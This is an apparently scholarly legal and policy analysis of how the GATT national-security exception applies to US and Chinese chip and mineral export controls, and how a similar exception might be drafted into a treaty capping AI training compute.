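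American policy on other buyers has changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for every destination and sorted countries into tiers by risk, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In 2026 it drafted and then abandoned its own worldwide licensing rule. It formally rescinded most of the Biden rule on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

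Meanwhile the administration reopened part of the Chinese market. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Exporters must certify that a sale will not delay any American order. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved licences for almost 879,000 chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Far fewer seem to have arrived. In July a senior official told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official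 says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

The rule that rescinded the diffusion framework also added restrictions. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre anywhere abroad that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one for most sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the government sees a high risk of resale. The rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made by foreign manufacturers. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that Samsung and TSMC stopped some shipments to Chinese customers, and that the Chinese AI company Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips.

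China's main leverage is in minerals. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in open retaliation for the new chip controls (Jaffe, *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, 2026). In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earths. After a deal that autumn, China suspended the ban on the three metals until 27 November 2026 but kept a ban on dual-use exports to American military users. The United States in turn put on hold for a year its rule extending restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025).

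### China's complaint

On 12 December 2022, China requested consultations over the American chip controls (DS615). USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the provisions China relied on, mainly the GATT rules on equal treatment and quantitative restrictions. China also made claims about publication, investment, patents and services.

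China mainly accuses the United States of using security as a cover for protecting its technological lead. It quotes the American export-control statute, whose stated aims include leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. It also says the American control list has about 2,800 items, compared with roughly 1,800 under international control regimes, and objects that the American rules apply to sales by companies in third countries.

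The United States agreed to consult but repeated its usual position that the WTO cannot review national security. Russia and Taiwan asked to join the talks. Washington refused Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine. It accepted Taiwan, noting in a USTR letter that Taiwan accounted for 26 per cent of global semiconductor revenue in 2021.

China has since revised its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, but the dispute has not gone beyond consultations. WTO rules have allowed China to request a panel since February 2023, and it has not explained why it hasn't done so. Two reasons seem likely. The United States could block an adverse report by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, and a ruling that narrowed the security exception would also weaken China's defence of its own mineral controls.

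### Do chip controls break GATT in the first place?

Jaffe calls it a surprisingly close question whether security-based export controls breach Article I or Article XI. No panel has decided it, and governments have usually argued about the exception without first settling whether there was a breach, as they did over American export licences in 1949. The security panels since the Russian case have examined the breach first, so a panel on chips would probably have to decide the question.

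Article XI forbids restrictions "made effective through quotas, import or export licences or other measures". In 1988, a GATT panel found that Japan had breached this rule by taking up to three months to issue export licences for semiconductors. In 1999, a panel ruled in a case about Indian import licences that any licence that officials may refuse is a restriction. That ruling counts against an argument the United States could make, that the drafters meant only licences that divide up a quota. The American practice of considering H200 sales one by one looks hard to distinguish from either the Japanese or the Indian licensing.

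The WTO's reporting rules also suggest that security controls can breach Article XI. Members must notify the WTO of all their restrictions and name the provision that justifies each. The WTO's guidance lists Article XXI as a possible justification, which would be pointless if security controls never breached Article XI.

Under Article I, China would compare its treatment with that of other buyers. In July 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favourable country group, which makes more licence exceptions available. China could claim the same advantage without having to identify a lost sale, because the rules protect the conditions under which companies compete.

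Jaffe doubts the Article I claim partly because nobody made one when the United States, the EU and Japan challenged China's limits on rare-earth exports. But China's quotas applied to all destinations, so the complainants had little discrimination to challenge, whereas a ban on one country plainly discriminates. The text of both articles favours China, and the absence of rulings reflects how rarely governments have complained.

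### Are the chips for an army?

The first defence is item (ii) of Article XXI(b), which covers goods supplied "directly or indirectly" to a military establishment. It is attractive to the United States because it does not depend on a crisis. The panel in the Hong Kong marking case observed that items (i) and (ii), unlike the emergency clause, concern fields of activity and do not refer to the gravity of a situation.

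Article XXI's exception for military supply plainly covers a chip sold to a Chinese army laboratory. It doesn't cover one that an online shop uses to recommend shoes, but an export ban blocks both sales. The exception applies to traffic carried on "for the purpose of" military supply, which suggests that someone has to show where the goods are going.

Jaffe draws on a test by the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, under which a panel would consider how likely a product is to reach an army, how sensitive its military uses are, and whether the invoking state faces military tension. Ikeda thinks chips built to military specifications could count as "implements of war", but ordinary high-end chips could count only with evidence of their purpose. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the ban. Jaffe concludes that item (ii) probably covers commercial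 chips too.

That evidence shows that some chips reach the army, but not that the trade as a whole has a military purpose. The better American argument is that customs officers cannot separate military from civilian sales at the border, because the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system, and a buyer can resell it or rent it out. If so, controlling all sales "relates to" the military part of the trade. This argument is persuasive for scarce, powerful chips, but less so for ordinary ones.

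The H200 approvals complicate a US defence under Article XXI. They included 75,000 chips for Alibaba, 150,000 for Tencent and 43,000 for Baidu, all of which are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubted that the Commerce Department had conducted "any serious national security review" before approving the licences. China's lawyers could ask why selling to these companies was acceptable in spring if their military links justify the rest of the controls.

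The United States can reasonably reply that Article XXI lets the invoking state judge what is necessary, so it may allow China a limited number of older chips while withholding the newest. The bureau describes its conditions as a way to keep China's computing capability from exceeding America's. But the condition that American customers come first seems more like industrial policy, and China can cite it when arguing that the aim is economic.

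A panel would probably accept an Article XXI defence for an export ban on advanced chips, because the plausibility test is lenient. But no panel has applied Article XXI(b)(ii), and governments still dispute how much of it is self-judging.

### Is there an emergency?

The second defence is harder to establish, because the marking panel required something close to a breakdown in relations. Asianet Newsable's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations*, citing CNN, reports that the Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule in November 2026, in the week that President Trump was due to visit China to meet Xi Jinping. On the day of the announcement, Trump said that selling China the less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Neither the planned visit nor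 the remark suggests that relations were close to breaking down.

A state must act during the emergency it invokes. Relations between the United States and China were much worse just before the first chip controls than before the later ones. In August 2022 China held large military exercises around Taiwan and cut off several channels of communication with the American armed forces. A panel might therefore find that the October 2022 rules were adopted during an emergency and that the November 2026 rules were not, although the later rules mostly close gaps in the earlier ones.

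China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony is also weak under Article XXI, because Beijing presented it as an answer to American controls and retaliation is not one of the circumstances the article lists. China's ban on dual-use exports to American military users is much easier to defend, because item (ii) describes almost exactly that trade.

### A ban, a licence for everyone and a licence for sale

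A government could control exports of an AI chip by banning sales to one rival, requiring a licence for sales to every country, or selling licences for a fee or a promise of investment.

The ban on one rival is the most openly discriminatory measure, but also the easiest to defend. It breaks Articles I and XI, but Article XXI has no rule against discrimination, and singling out the rival makes the link to a security threat clearer. The government has to show either that the rival's army is a likely user of the chips or that relations are in crisis.

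Requiring a licence for exports to every country seems fairer, and it might satisfy Article I if officials applied the same criteria everywhere. It would still break Article XI as long as officials could refuse licences. To justify the requirement under Article XXI, the United States would have to explain what threat a sale to Portugal poses. That would be difficult, because an emergency between Washington and Beijing does not make Portugal a danger, and few of the chips Portugal buys supply any army.

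The security case for restricting chip sales to third countries has to rest on the risk of resale. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its China controls, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Licensing that involves checking buyers and forbidding resale has a plausible connection to that problem, but the connection is weaker for a ceiling on how many chips an ally may buy for itself. The diffusion rule would have set such ceilings for most of the world, including NATO members Poland and Portugal. To justify them, the United States would have needed to argue that chips are likely to be diverted from large stocks anywhere, or that leaving its allies with less computing power protects it.

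The licence now required for five countries does not apply if the recipient or its parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided that the supplier reports the shipments. American authorities can supervise an American company more easily, so the exemption may be a sincere security measure. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over Malaysian ones in Malaysia. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the separate control on data centres that serve Chinese customers has no such exemption. That control is therefore easier to defend on security grounds.

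A licence granted in return for payment is the hardest to defend. When President Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, he said that the US government would receive 25 per cent of the proceeds. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan must be tested in the United States on their way to China, so the government can charge a tariff when they enter the country. However, the United States had promised other WTO members duty-free entry for semiconductors.

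A straightforward fee would break a different rule, GATT Article VIII, which limits charges connected with exporting, other than export duties, to the approximate cost of the service provided. A quarter of the price of a $30,000 chip is $7,500, far more than processing a licence costs. The government could call the payment an export duty, which Article XI permits, but a duty charged only on sales to China would break Article I.

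Article XXI then does little to justify the payment, because the government would have to claim that it considers the payment necessary for its security. The payment doesn't change what the chip does or where it is used, so it can't make a dangerous sale safe, and security can't explain restricting a sale that was already safe.

The best counterargument is that a government entitled to refuse every sale may also allow some on terms, since the buyer is better off than under a ban. But the exception protects only what the invoking state considers necessary, and allowing the sale for a price suggests that the state doesn't consider refusal necessary. A panel on Chinese raw materials reasoned similarly in 2011 when it said that a licence may implement a justified restriction if it adds no further restriction. The Appellate Body later set that finding aside on procedural grounds, so it is only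 a guide.

An investment pledge is somewhat more defensible than a fee, depending on what the buyer promises. A secure data centre built under the exporter's supervision could reduce the risk of diversion, but a car factory in Ohio could not. A pledge to finance chip plants falls in between, and it would face the same objection that defeated the steel tariffs, that strengthening an industry at home is not a response to an emergency abroad.

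### When the chip stays put and the customer logs in

A Chinese laboratory can rent a chip in Malaysia and send its data there over the internet. The US Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because nothing was shipped to the user. It now maintains that chips exported for this purpose have needed a licence since October 2023, when it restricted sales "for an entity" based in China. The law firm WilmerHale questions whether the statute gives the bureau authority over the service itself, because Congress has not passed a bill that would have granted that authority.

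The threshold for the new control is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so about 760 H200s reach the threshold. The limit applies to the computing power made available to companies from China and other embargoed countries, and linked data centres count together. Operators that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Renting out capacity solely for commercial recommendation systems is exempt, which helps the United States argue that it is not trying to suppress ordinary Chinese commerce.

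Trade law treats renting out a chip differently from exporting one. If an operator in Malaysia rents its chips to a Chinese customer instead of a Thai one, no good crosses a border, so Article XI of GATT hardly applies. The relevant agreement is GATS, the WTO agreement on services, which has no general ban on export restrictions. Its rules on market access and equal treatment protect foreign services and their suppliers, but do not directly protect foreign customers. If the United States forbade American cloud companies to serve a laboratory in Beijing, China would struggle to identify an obligation that the ban violated.

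China would have to argue that the laboratory is a supplier too. It sells AI services abroad, and it now has more trouble getting computing power than a Japanese competitor does. The argument is plausible but untested, because GATS applies to measures "affecting" trade in services and WTO tribunals have read that word broadly. China's existing services claim in DS615 is narrower. China alleges that the United States is unreasonable and biased in how it administers its limits on what Americans may do for Chinese chipmakers, and the rule it cites applies only in sectors that a member has promised to open.

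Malaysia might have a better case than China. Its data centres lose customers because of American conditions on chips they bought lawfully, and the conditions take effect when the chips are exported. A panel could apply GATT and GATS to the same measure, as the Appellate Body did in the bananas dispute.

The security exception in GATS largely repeats Article XXI and includes an item on services supplied "directly or indirectly" to provision a military establishment. In one respect, cloud services fit that item more easily than chips fit Article XXI, because the operator can see who the customer is and keep a record. This also makes a blanket refusal look less necessary, though the state invoking the exception still decides what is necessary. GATS would also require the United States to notify the measure.

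### Can treaty members refuse chips to outsiders?

Suppose 20 states sign a compute-control treaty and agree to sell AI chips only to one another. Brazil declines to join. The treaty cannot take away Brazil's rights under GATT, because a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it. Brazil could therefore complain against any WTO member that refused to sell it chips. North Korea could not, because it is outside the WTO.

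Each selling country would then need its own defence under Article XXI. Brazil is not in crisis with any of them, and refusing to sign a treaty is hardly an emergency comparable to war. Few of the chips would go to Brazil's army. The sellers could argue that Brazil would resell chips to a dangerous buyer, but they would need evidence about Brazil, and if Brazil offered to accept inspections, that would address most of the concern. A treaty that bars chip sales to countries only because they haven't signed it would therefore probably violate GATT.

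A treaty that let non-members buy chips on equivalent conditions would be easier to defend at the WTO. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricts trade in them with non-members but exempts those that show they comply with its limits. No state has challenged these rules at the WTO. If the treaty's aim was to prevent AI accidents, drafters could also try to rely on GATT's general exception for protecting human life. Exempting non-members with comparable safeguards would help the treaty meet that exception's tests of necessity and non-discrimination.

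The safer course is to ask WTO members for a waiver. Governments did this for the Kimberley Process, a scheme launched in 2003 to keep rebel armies from financing wars with rough diamonds. Its participants certify the diamonds they export and trade only with other participants. This discriminates against non-participants, so 11 WTO members, including the United States, Canada and Japan, obtained a waiver in May 2003 from the rules on equal treatment and quantitative restrictions. It applied retroactively from January 2003 until the end of 2006, and members later extended it. Members granted the waiver to provide legal certainty, without deciding whether the trade ban would have been lawful otherwise.

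In 2004 the scheme's participants removed the Republic of the Congo, a WTO member, because it could not account for exporting far more diamonds than it seemed to mine. It returned in 2007.

A chip waiver would be much harder to obtain than the Kimberley waiver was. A waiver formally needs 125 votes, the same as an interpretation, but in practice it needs consensus. Almost any diamond-trading state could join Kimberley by setting up certificates, so few had a reason to object. A state that refused limits on its AI industry would have a strong reason to object, and if that state were China or the United States, it could bring allies into the opposition. The waiver would also have to state its conditions and an end date, and members would review it every year. An excluded state could still bring a non-violation complaint for the trade it lost, because WTO rules expressly preserve that right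 even when a waiver allows the measure.

A binding decision by the UN Security Council would make the vote in Geneva unnecessary. Paragraph (c) of Article XXI covers a member that obeys such a decision, and the UN Charter prevails over other treaties. The Council used this power on diamonds before the Kimberley Process existed, requiring all states in 1998 to ban Angolan diamonds that lacked a government certificate and doing the same for Sierra Leone in 2000. If it made a similar decision on chips, Article XXI would cover every government that obeyed, and none would have to prove an emergency or a military buyer.

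But any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision. The Council could therefore act against a smaller state that refused controls accepted by the United States, China and Russia, but not against one of those three. Paragraph (c) also covers only obligations, so it may not apply if the Council merely "calls upon" states to withhold chips, which could be read as a recommendation.

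## How would the clause work in a treaty limiting computing power?

No treaty limiting computing power is in force, but researchers have drafted or outlined several. Any account of how an essential-security exception would work in one therefore rests on those drafts, the record of trade and arms treaties, and arithmetic about how fast chips can train an AI system.

### What the drafts contain

Most of the drafts measure AI training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems, civilian or military, that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. Under its terms, parties that disagree about the treaty must consult and seek a peaceful settlement, but none can force another into court. A party may withdraw on six months' notice if it states which "extraordinary events"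 have jeopardised its supreme interests.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the same limit for new training runs but far more supervision. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans before it is safe. Inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, with a technical body under it.

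A state leaving the 2025 agreement must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must transfer its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines to approved control or put them permanently out of use. The withdrawal clause in an earlier annotated draft (Article XV) is almost the same, but an international agency alone would supervise the transfer, without the Executive Council. Under both texts, a state that has left can still face "protective actions" if credible evidence shows it is trying to build superintelligence. In the 2025 agreement, these include cyber-sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware.

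*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a Secure Chips Agreement but does not draft its articles. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not comply with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. A state could regain access by complying.

Neither Miotti's treaty nor the 2025 agreement has an essential-security exception, so a party that wants to exceed the limit lawfully has to leave. Scher and colleagues do allow some narrower kinds of flexibility:

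- The technical body may authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China objects.
- Parties normally give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. In an emergency they may move the chips first and report the transfer as soon as practicable.
- Facilities that matter to national security may admit foreign inspectors less often and rely more on automated checks.

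The emergency transfer provision most resembles Article XXI, because it lets a party act on its own judgment. But it relaxes only the notice rule. The chips remain subject to the training limits, and the technical body verifies the transfer afterward.

The voting rules would give the United States and China stronger protection. Both must agree to any inspection of a suspected site, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. The same rule seems to apply to a finding that a party has broken the agreement. Each would therefore have, in effect, a self-judging exception from scrutiny, though not from the limits, and no other member would have one.

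The draft also lets a single party launch protective actions based on its own reading of the evidence, subject to later review. This gives the power of self-judgment to a state that wants to stop a training run, whereas copying GATT's exception into a compute treaty would give it to a state that wants to start one.

### Withholding chips and exceeding the limit

A state that invokes the clause might withhold chips it had promised to another member, or it might do something the treaty restricts, such as training a system above the limit or turning inspectors away. One clause could cover all of these acts, but their consequences are very different.

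Withholding chips is much like an ordinary embargo. Suppose Country B has promised Country A 50,000 advanced chips a year, worth about $1.6 billion at 2025 prices, and stops deliveries because it fears that A's army will get them. A loses time and money, but B can resume deliveries later, and in the meantime A can withhold something of similar value. The rebalancing proposals made for trade would suit this case fairly well. Some of the loss is permanent because chips fall behind newer generations within months or years, as Belfield points out. A treaty could reduce that loss by requiring B to supply current models when it resumes deliveries.

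The existing drafts do not clearly guarantee anyone access to chips. The agreement by Scher and colleagues gives sales between members a "presumption of approval", which restrains the technical body but does not oblige a company or government to sell. Importing states would probably want a firmer guarantee, since access to chips is one of the main benefits of joining.

Exceeding the training limit is harder to undo, because the trained system still exists after the emergency. It can also be done quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 280,000 hours on one chip. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do the same computation in about three hours.

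Refusing an inspection falls in between. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and lets others check it. The operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. If a government shut inspectors out of the 100,000-chip centre for one day, it would leave 2.4 million chip-hours unverified, enough for eight runs at the limit. Those hours might remain unverified even if the inspectors were readmitted the next morning.

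### Secrecy and verification

The right to withhold information under Article XXI(a) does limited harm in trade because bans are usually public. In a compute treaty, the withheld information might be the only evidence of what a government had done.

The agreement by Scher and colleagues requires each party to register the location, type and quantity of the chips in its large clusters, and to update the register at least every 90 days. For training runs above 10²² FLOP, the party must also show inspectors the code and data. A defence ministry could sincerely consider almost all of this information about its own data centres sensitive. If the treaty copied paragraph (a), the ministry could leave those centres off the register without breaking any rule.

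Other members could not reliably find the missing sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden facilities is the first part of verification to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A centre with 5,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two and a half days.

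Commercial records have gaps too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which could match only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the facilities that house them. Epoch looked only at large facilities and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or more still had no known owner.

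Withholding information in good faith would do much of the same damage. If A had good reasons to withhold the details of ten military sites, B still could not tell whether A was training a forbidden system at one of them. B might then withhold ten sites of its own. Scher and Thiergart think many AI agreements could be verified, but only with some participation from the monitored states. Physical access matters especially now because it can often substitute for technical methods that are still years from ready.

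A safer clause would require a government to prove compliance but let it choose how. For example, inspectors could limit how fast data moves in and out of small groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but very slow links to the outside. Such a group could still be used to answer users' questions, but it could not be used efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but would not need access to the code. The government would still have to disclose that the site exists, which is probably the least it could disclose for verification to work.

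### What the other members may do in return

If A exceeds the training limit under an exception, the other members can withdraw benefits, such as chips, cloud services or access to shared research. They can also free themselves from the limit. Trade treaties allow both responses, since an affected state may suspend "concessions or obligations". Trade lawyers have had little reason to distinguish between them, because if B answers A's tariff with its own, both are somewhat poorer, but B's tariff does not make A's more dangerous.

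In a compute treaty, matching the other side's conduct could start the race the treaty was meant to prevent. Suppose A trains a system with 100 times the permitted computation, and B and C claim the right to do the same. There would then be three such systems, and no government could be sure the others would stop there. Only states with many chips would gain from this right, and they would use it at once. A government that expected the limits to collapse would also have a reason to train early.

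However, there is a serious argument for matching. A's lead is valuable mainly because the others are holding back, so A has less to gain from the exception if it knows that B will start its own run the next day. B can also make this threat without relying on any court, chip company or ally. Arms-control treaties have long depended on similar threats.

But that threat works only while A believes it and holds back. Once A has invoked the exception, B must either carry out a dangerous threat or show that it was empty. Withdrawing chips has the advantage that B can do it in stages and reverse it. A treaty could therefore state that an exempted act suspends the other parties' duties to supply chips, services and research, but leaves the training limits and inspections in force for everyone else. B could still withdraw from the treaty if it felt too exposed, so the rule would slow a race but might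 not prevent one.

A suspension could also apply to chips already delivered. Scher and colleagues mention "killswitches" that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, and hardware locks that need regular approval from several parties. They leave both out of their draft to keep the measures minimal. Few governments would willingly let a rival switch off their data centres, and the switch would be a target for hackers. But without such a device, a state that already had enough chips for its training run would lose only future supplies.

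### A worked case

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, and Country A has a data centre with 100,000 H100s. A comes to believe a hostile neighbour outside the treaty is preparing cyberattacks run by AI. On 1 March 2031, A invokes the exception and starts training a system to find weaknesses in A's own networks. It plans to use 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit and about 50 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the run will take 117 days and end on 26 June.

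A simple inequality shows when the treaty would deter A:

G < p × r × L

G is what A gains from the run, p is the chance that the other members find out, r is the chance that they then withdraw benefits, and L is what A loses if they do. A should hold back when G is smaller than the expected loss, p × r × L. Using invented values, suppose A values the finished system at $20 billion, so G is $20 billion. A receives $12 billion a year in chips, cloud services and shared research from the other members, and it expects any cut-off to last three years, so L is $36 billion.

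Under a **bare self-judging clause**, A need not tell anyone about the run, so the others have perhaps a 50 per cent chance of finding out. If they do, they have no right to respond, and withholding promised chips would break the treaty, so A puts the chance of a cut-off at 20 per cent. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × $36 billion, or $3.6 billion, so A goes ahead.

**Notification.** A must now report the run by the day it starts. The chance that the others find out rises to 90 per cent, allowing for possible cheating by A. They still have no right to respond, so the expected loss rises only to about $6.5 billion.

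**Consultation.** A must also hold talks for 30 days, until 31 March. B offers to share intelligence about the neighbour and to test A's networks with a permitted system if A drops its run. A thinks this would give it $8 billion of the $20 billion benefit, so the extra gain from its own run falls to $12 billion, which is still more than the expected loss. A keeps training during the talks and has finished a quarter of the run by 31 March.

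With suspension allowed, the other members may stop supplying A from 31 March if the talks fail. This raises the chance of a cut-off to 80 per cent and the expected loss to about $25.9 billion, so A has reason to drop the run.

| Terms of the exception | A's gain from the run | Expected loss | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judging, nothing more | $20 billion | $3.6 billion | Trains |
| With notification | $20 billion | $6.5 billion | Trains |
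| With notification and consultation | $12 billion | $6.5 billion | Trains |
| With notification, consultation and suspension | $12 billion | $25.9 billion | Holds back |

Only the last addition, the right to suspend, changes A's decision, but it depends on notification and consultation. Without them, the expected loss would be $14.4 billion against a gain of $20 billion, and A would train. Notification makes a response more likely because the other parties know what has happened. Consultation gives A another way to get some of what it wants.

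The result depends most on how likely A thinks the others are to act. With all three additions in place, A holds back only if it puts the chance of a cut-off above about 37 per cent. B's chip companies would probably lobby against losing a customer, so an automatic cut-off would be more credible than one that needed a new decision by each government.

The length of the suspension matters just as much. If A expected supplies to resume after six months, L would be only $6 billion and the expected loss about $4.3 billion, yet A would keep the trained system long after the suspension ended. The treaty should therefore tie the return of benefits to what A does with the system, such as placing it under joint supervision, rather than to a date.

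WTO rules normally limit retaliation to the value of the trade lost, and that limit would be hard to apply here. An arbitrator can roughly estimate lost sales of machine tools, but B and C may have lost no sales because of A's training run. They face a greater risk, and there is no accepted way to put a price on it. If the treaty allowed only an "equivalent" response, A could argue that the proper amount was close to zero. A fixed list of benefits that members lose when they exceed the limit would avoid that argument, but it would need several steps to distinguish small violations from large ones.

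### Where deterrence fails

No realistic loss of trade would deter a government that expected a decisive advantage. If A thought its system would bring lasting military superiority, it might value the run at $1 trillion, and even a certain loss of $36 billion would not deter it. Scher and colleagues accept that a superintelligence could give whoever controlled it unrivalled power. But they think developers are not on course to control one, and a leader who agreed would see no gain in building it. The hardest leaders to deter are therefore those who are confident they can control the system. A penalty will not be enough to stop them, so the treaty has to make the run physically difficult through inspections and control over the chips.

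Deterrence also fails against a supplier that needs nothing from the others, because L is then close to zero. No supplier seems to be in that position now. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors. A country that designs the chips would still need the others to make them. This mutual dependence could weaken, because China has an emerging supply chain of its own, according to Scher and colleagues. If a broader treaty also provided benefits such as research and other services, members would have more to withhold from a self-sufficient chipmaker.

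Timing is a more immediate problem. If A wanted only 10²⁶ FLOP, still a hundred times the limit, its run would take less than 12 days and be over by 13 March, while the talks would continue until 31 March. The threat of suspension might have deterred A beforehand, but if it did not, suspension could only punish A for a run that had already finished.

Shorter deadlines are of limited help. The agreement by Scher and colleagues requires a party to acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the maximum the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation. In five days, A's data centre could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 40 times the limit.

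Better training methods would shorten the time further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. After three more years at that rate, A could get the results of its 117-day run in little more than four days on the same chips. Their agreement restricts research partly to prevent such gains, but a treaty without those restrictions would have to keep lowering its limits and shortening its deadlines. Requiring notice and talks before a run starts would be simpler.

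### Drafting options

A treaty could list the circumstances in which a party may invoke the exception, as GATT does, so that reviewers could check whether one of them applied. GATT's list would be a poor choice, because its item on goods and materials for a military establishment could cover almost any large training run. Armies can use the same AI systems as everyone else. A better list might include an armed attack on the party, or a finding by the technical body that a non-member had exceeded the limit. Drafters would still leave out some real emergency, and a government facing it would then interpret the list too broadly or ignore it.

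An expiry date would be more useful for withholding chips or restricting inspectors than for a training run. If permission to do either lasted only 30 days, a government would then have to decide again whether it still had a reason. The agreement by Scher and colleagues has a similar rule. The head of the technical body may change the training limits at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. When an exemption for a training run expires, the trained system remains. Since copies of it are just files, a promise to delete it would be hard to verify. Members could restrict exempted runs to facilities built to stop such files from leaving. Scher and Thiergart consider that approach promising for monitoring how AI systems are used, but security strong enough against a determined government takes time to develop.

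The strictest option is to have no exception for the core limits. Parties could invoke security to delay a chip delivery or protect the details of a military site, but not to exceed the training limit or refuse all inspection. The existing drafts come close to this, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets parties withdraw instead of giving them an exception. A party that exceeded the limit would be breaking the treaty, so the others could legally take countermeasures. But a government in a real emergency cannot wait six or 12 months to withdraw, so it may cheat.

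Interim suspension would address the timing problem by stopping the chips, or at least the training run, while the parties talked. Scher and colleagues would already require operators to power off hardware when inspectors cannot be sure that its use is permitted, and Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. But a shutdown would also cut off hospitals and businesses that use existing AI systems on the same chips. Slowing the connections between chips would be more precise, because it would block large-scale training but leave many ordinary services running.

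At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, a 30-day pause of A's data centre would cost $144 million, a small sum beside the $20 billion that A expects to gain. But if A's emergency were real, the delay could matter far more than the rent. Other members could also raise false alarms to hold up a rival. A short automatic pause of perhaps ten days, which only a vote of uninvolved members could extend, would reduce both risks.

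Technical review of the facts fits well with any of these options. Experts would establish how many operations a run had used, whether its results had left the building, and whether a listed event had occurred, but they would not decide whether the run was necessary. This is essentially the split reading of Article XXI, with engineers in place of trade panellists. The engineers could probably report within days if they had access to the site, but they would struggle to check claims based on secret intelligence, such as A's belief about its neighbour. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could veto the technical body's decisions, so reviewers would be safer issuing a factual report that needed nobody's approval.

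A treaty with real training limits would probably work best with no exception to those limits, a narrow and temporary exception for deliveries and sensitive sites, and an automatic pause when the parties disagree about whether a run is permitted. This leaves the parties less room to judge for themselves when an exception applies than any trade agreement does, but a mistaken training run is much harder to reverse than a mistaken tariff.

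### Would states join without an exception?

The strongest objection to such a strict treaty is that the most important states might refuse to sign it. Governments have insisted on security exceptions in hundreds of trade agreements, where much less is at stake. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent members of the UN Security Council would join only if the agreement served their national security, and that the political will does not yet exist. They also expect armies and intelligence agencies to resist any monitoring of their data centres. If China and the United States would accept a treaty only with a security exception, that treaty might reduce the danger more than a stricter one that neither would sign.

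The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and no essential-security exception, which suggests that a treaty does not always need one. But it let five states keep the nuclear weapons they already had, so the most powerful members gave up much less than the rest. A compute treaty would also restrain the leading AI powers. The voting rules that Scher and colleagues propose might reassure the United States and China, but other states could reasonably ask why only those two should be able to block inspections.

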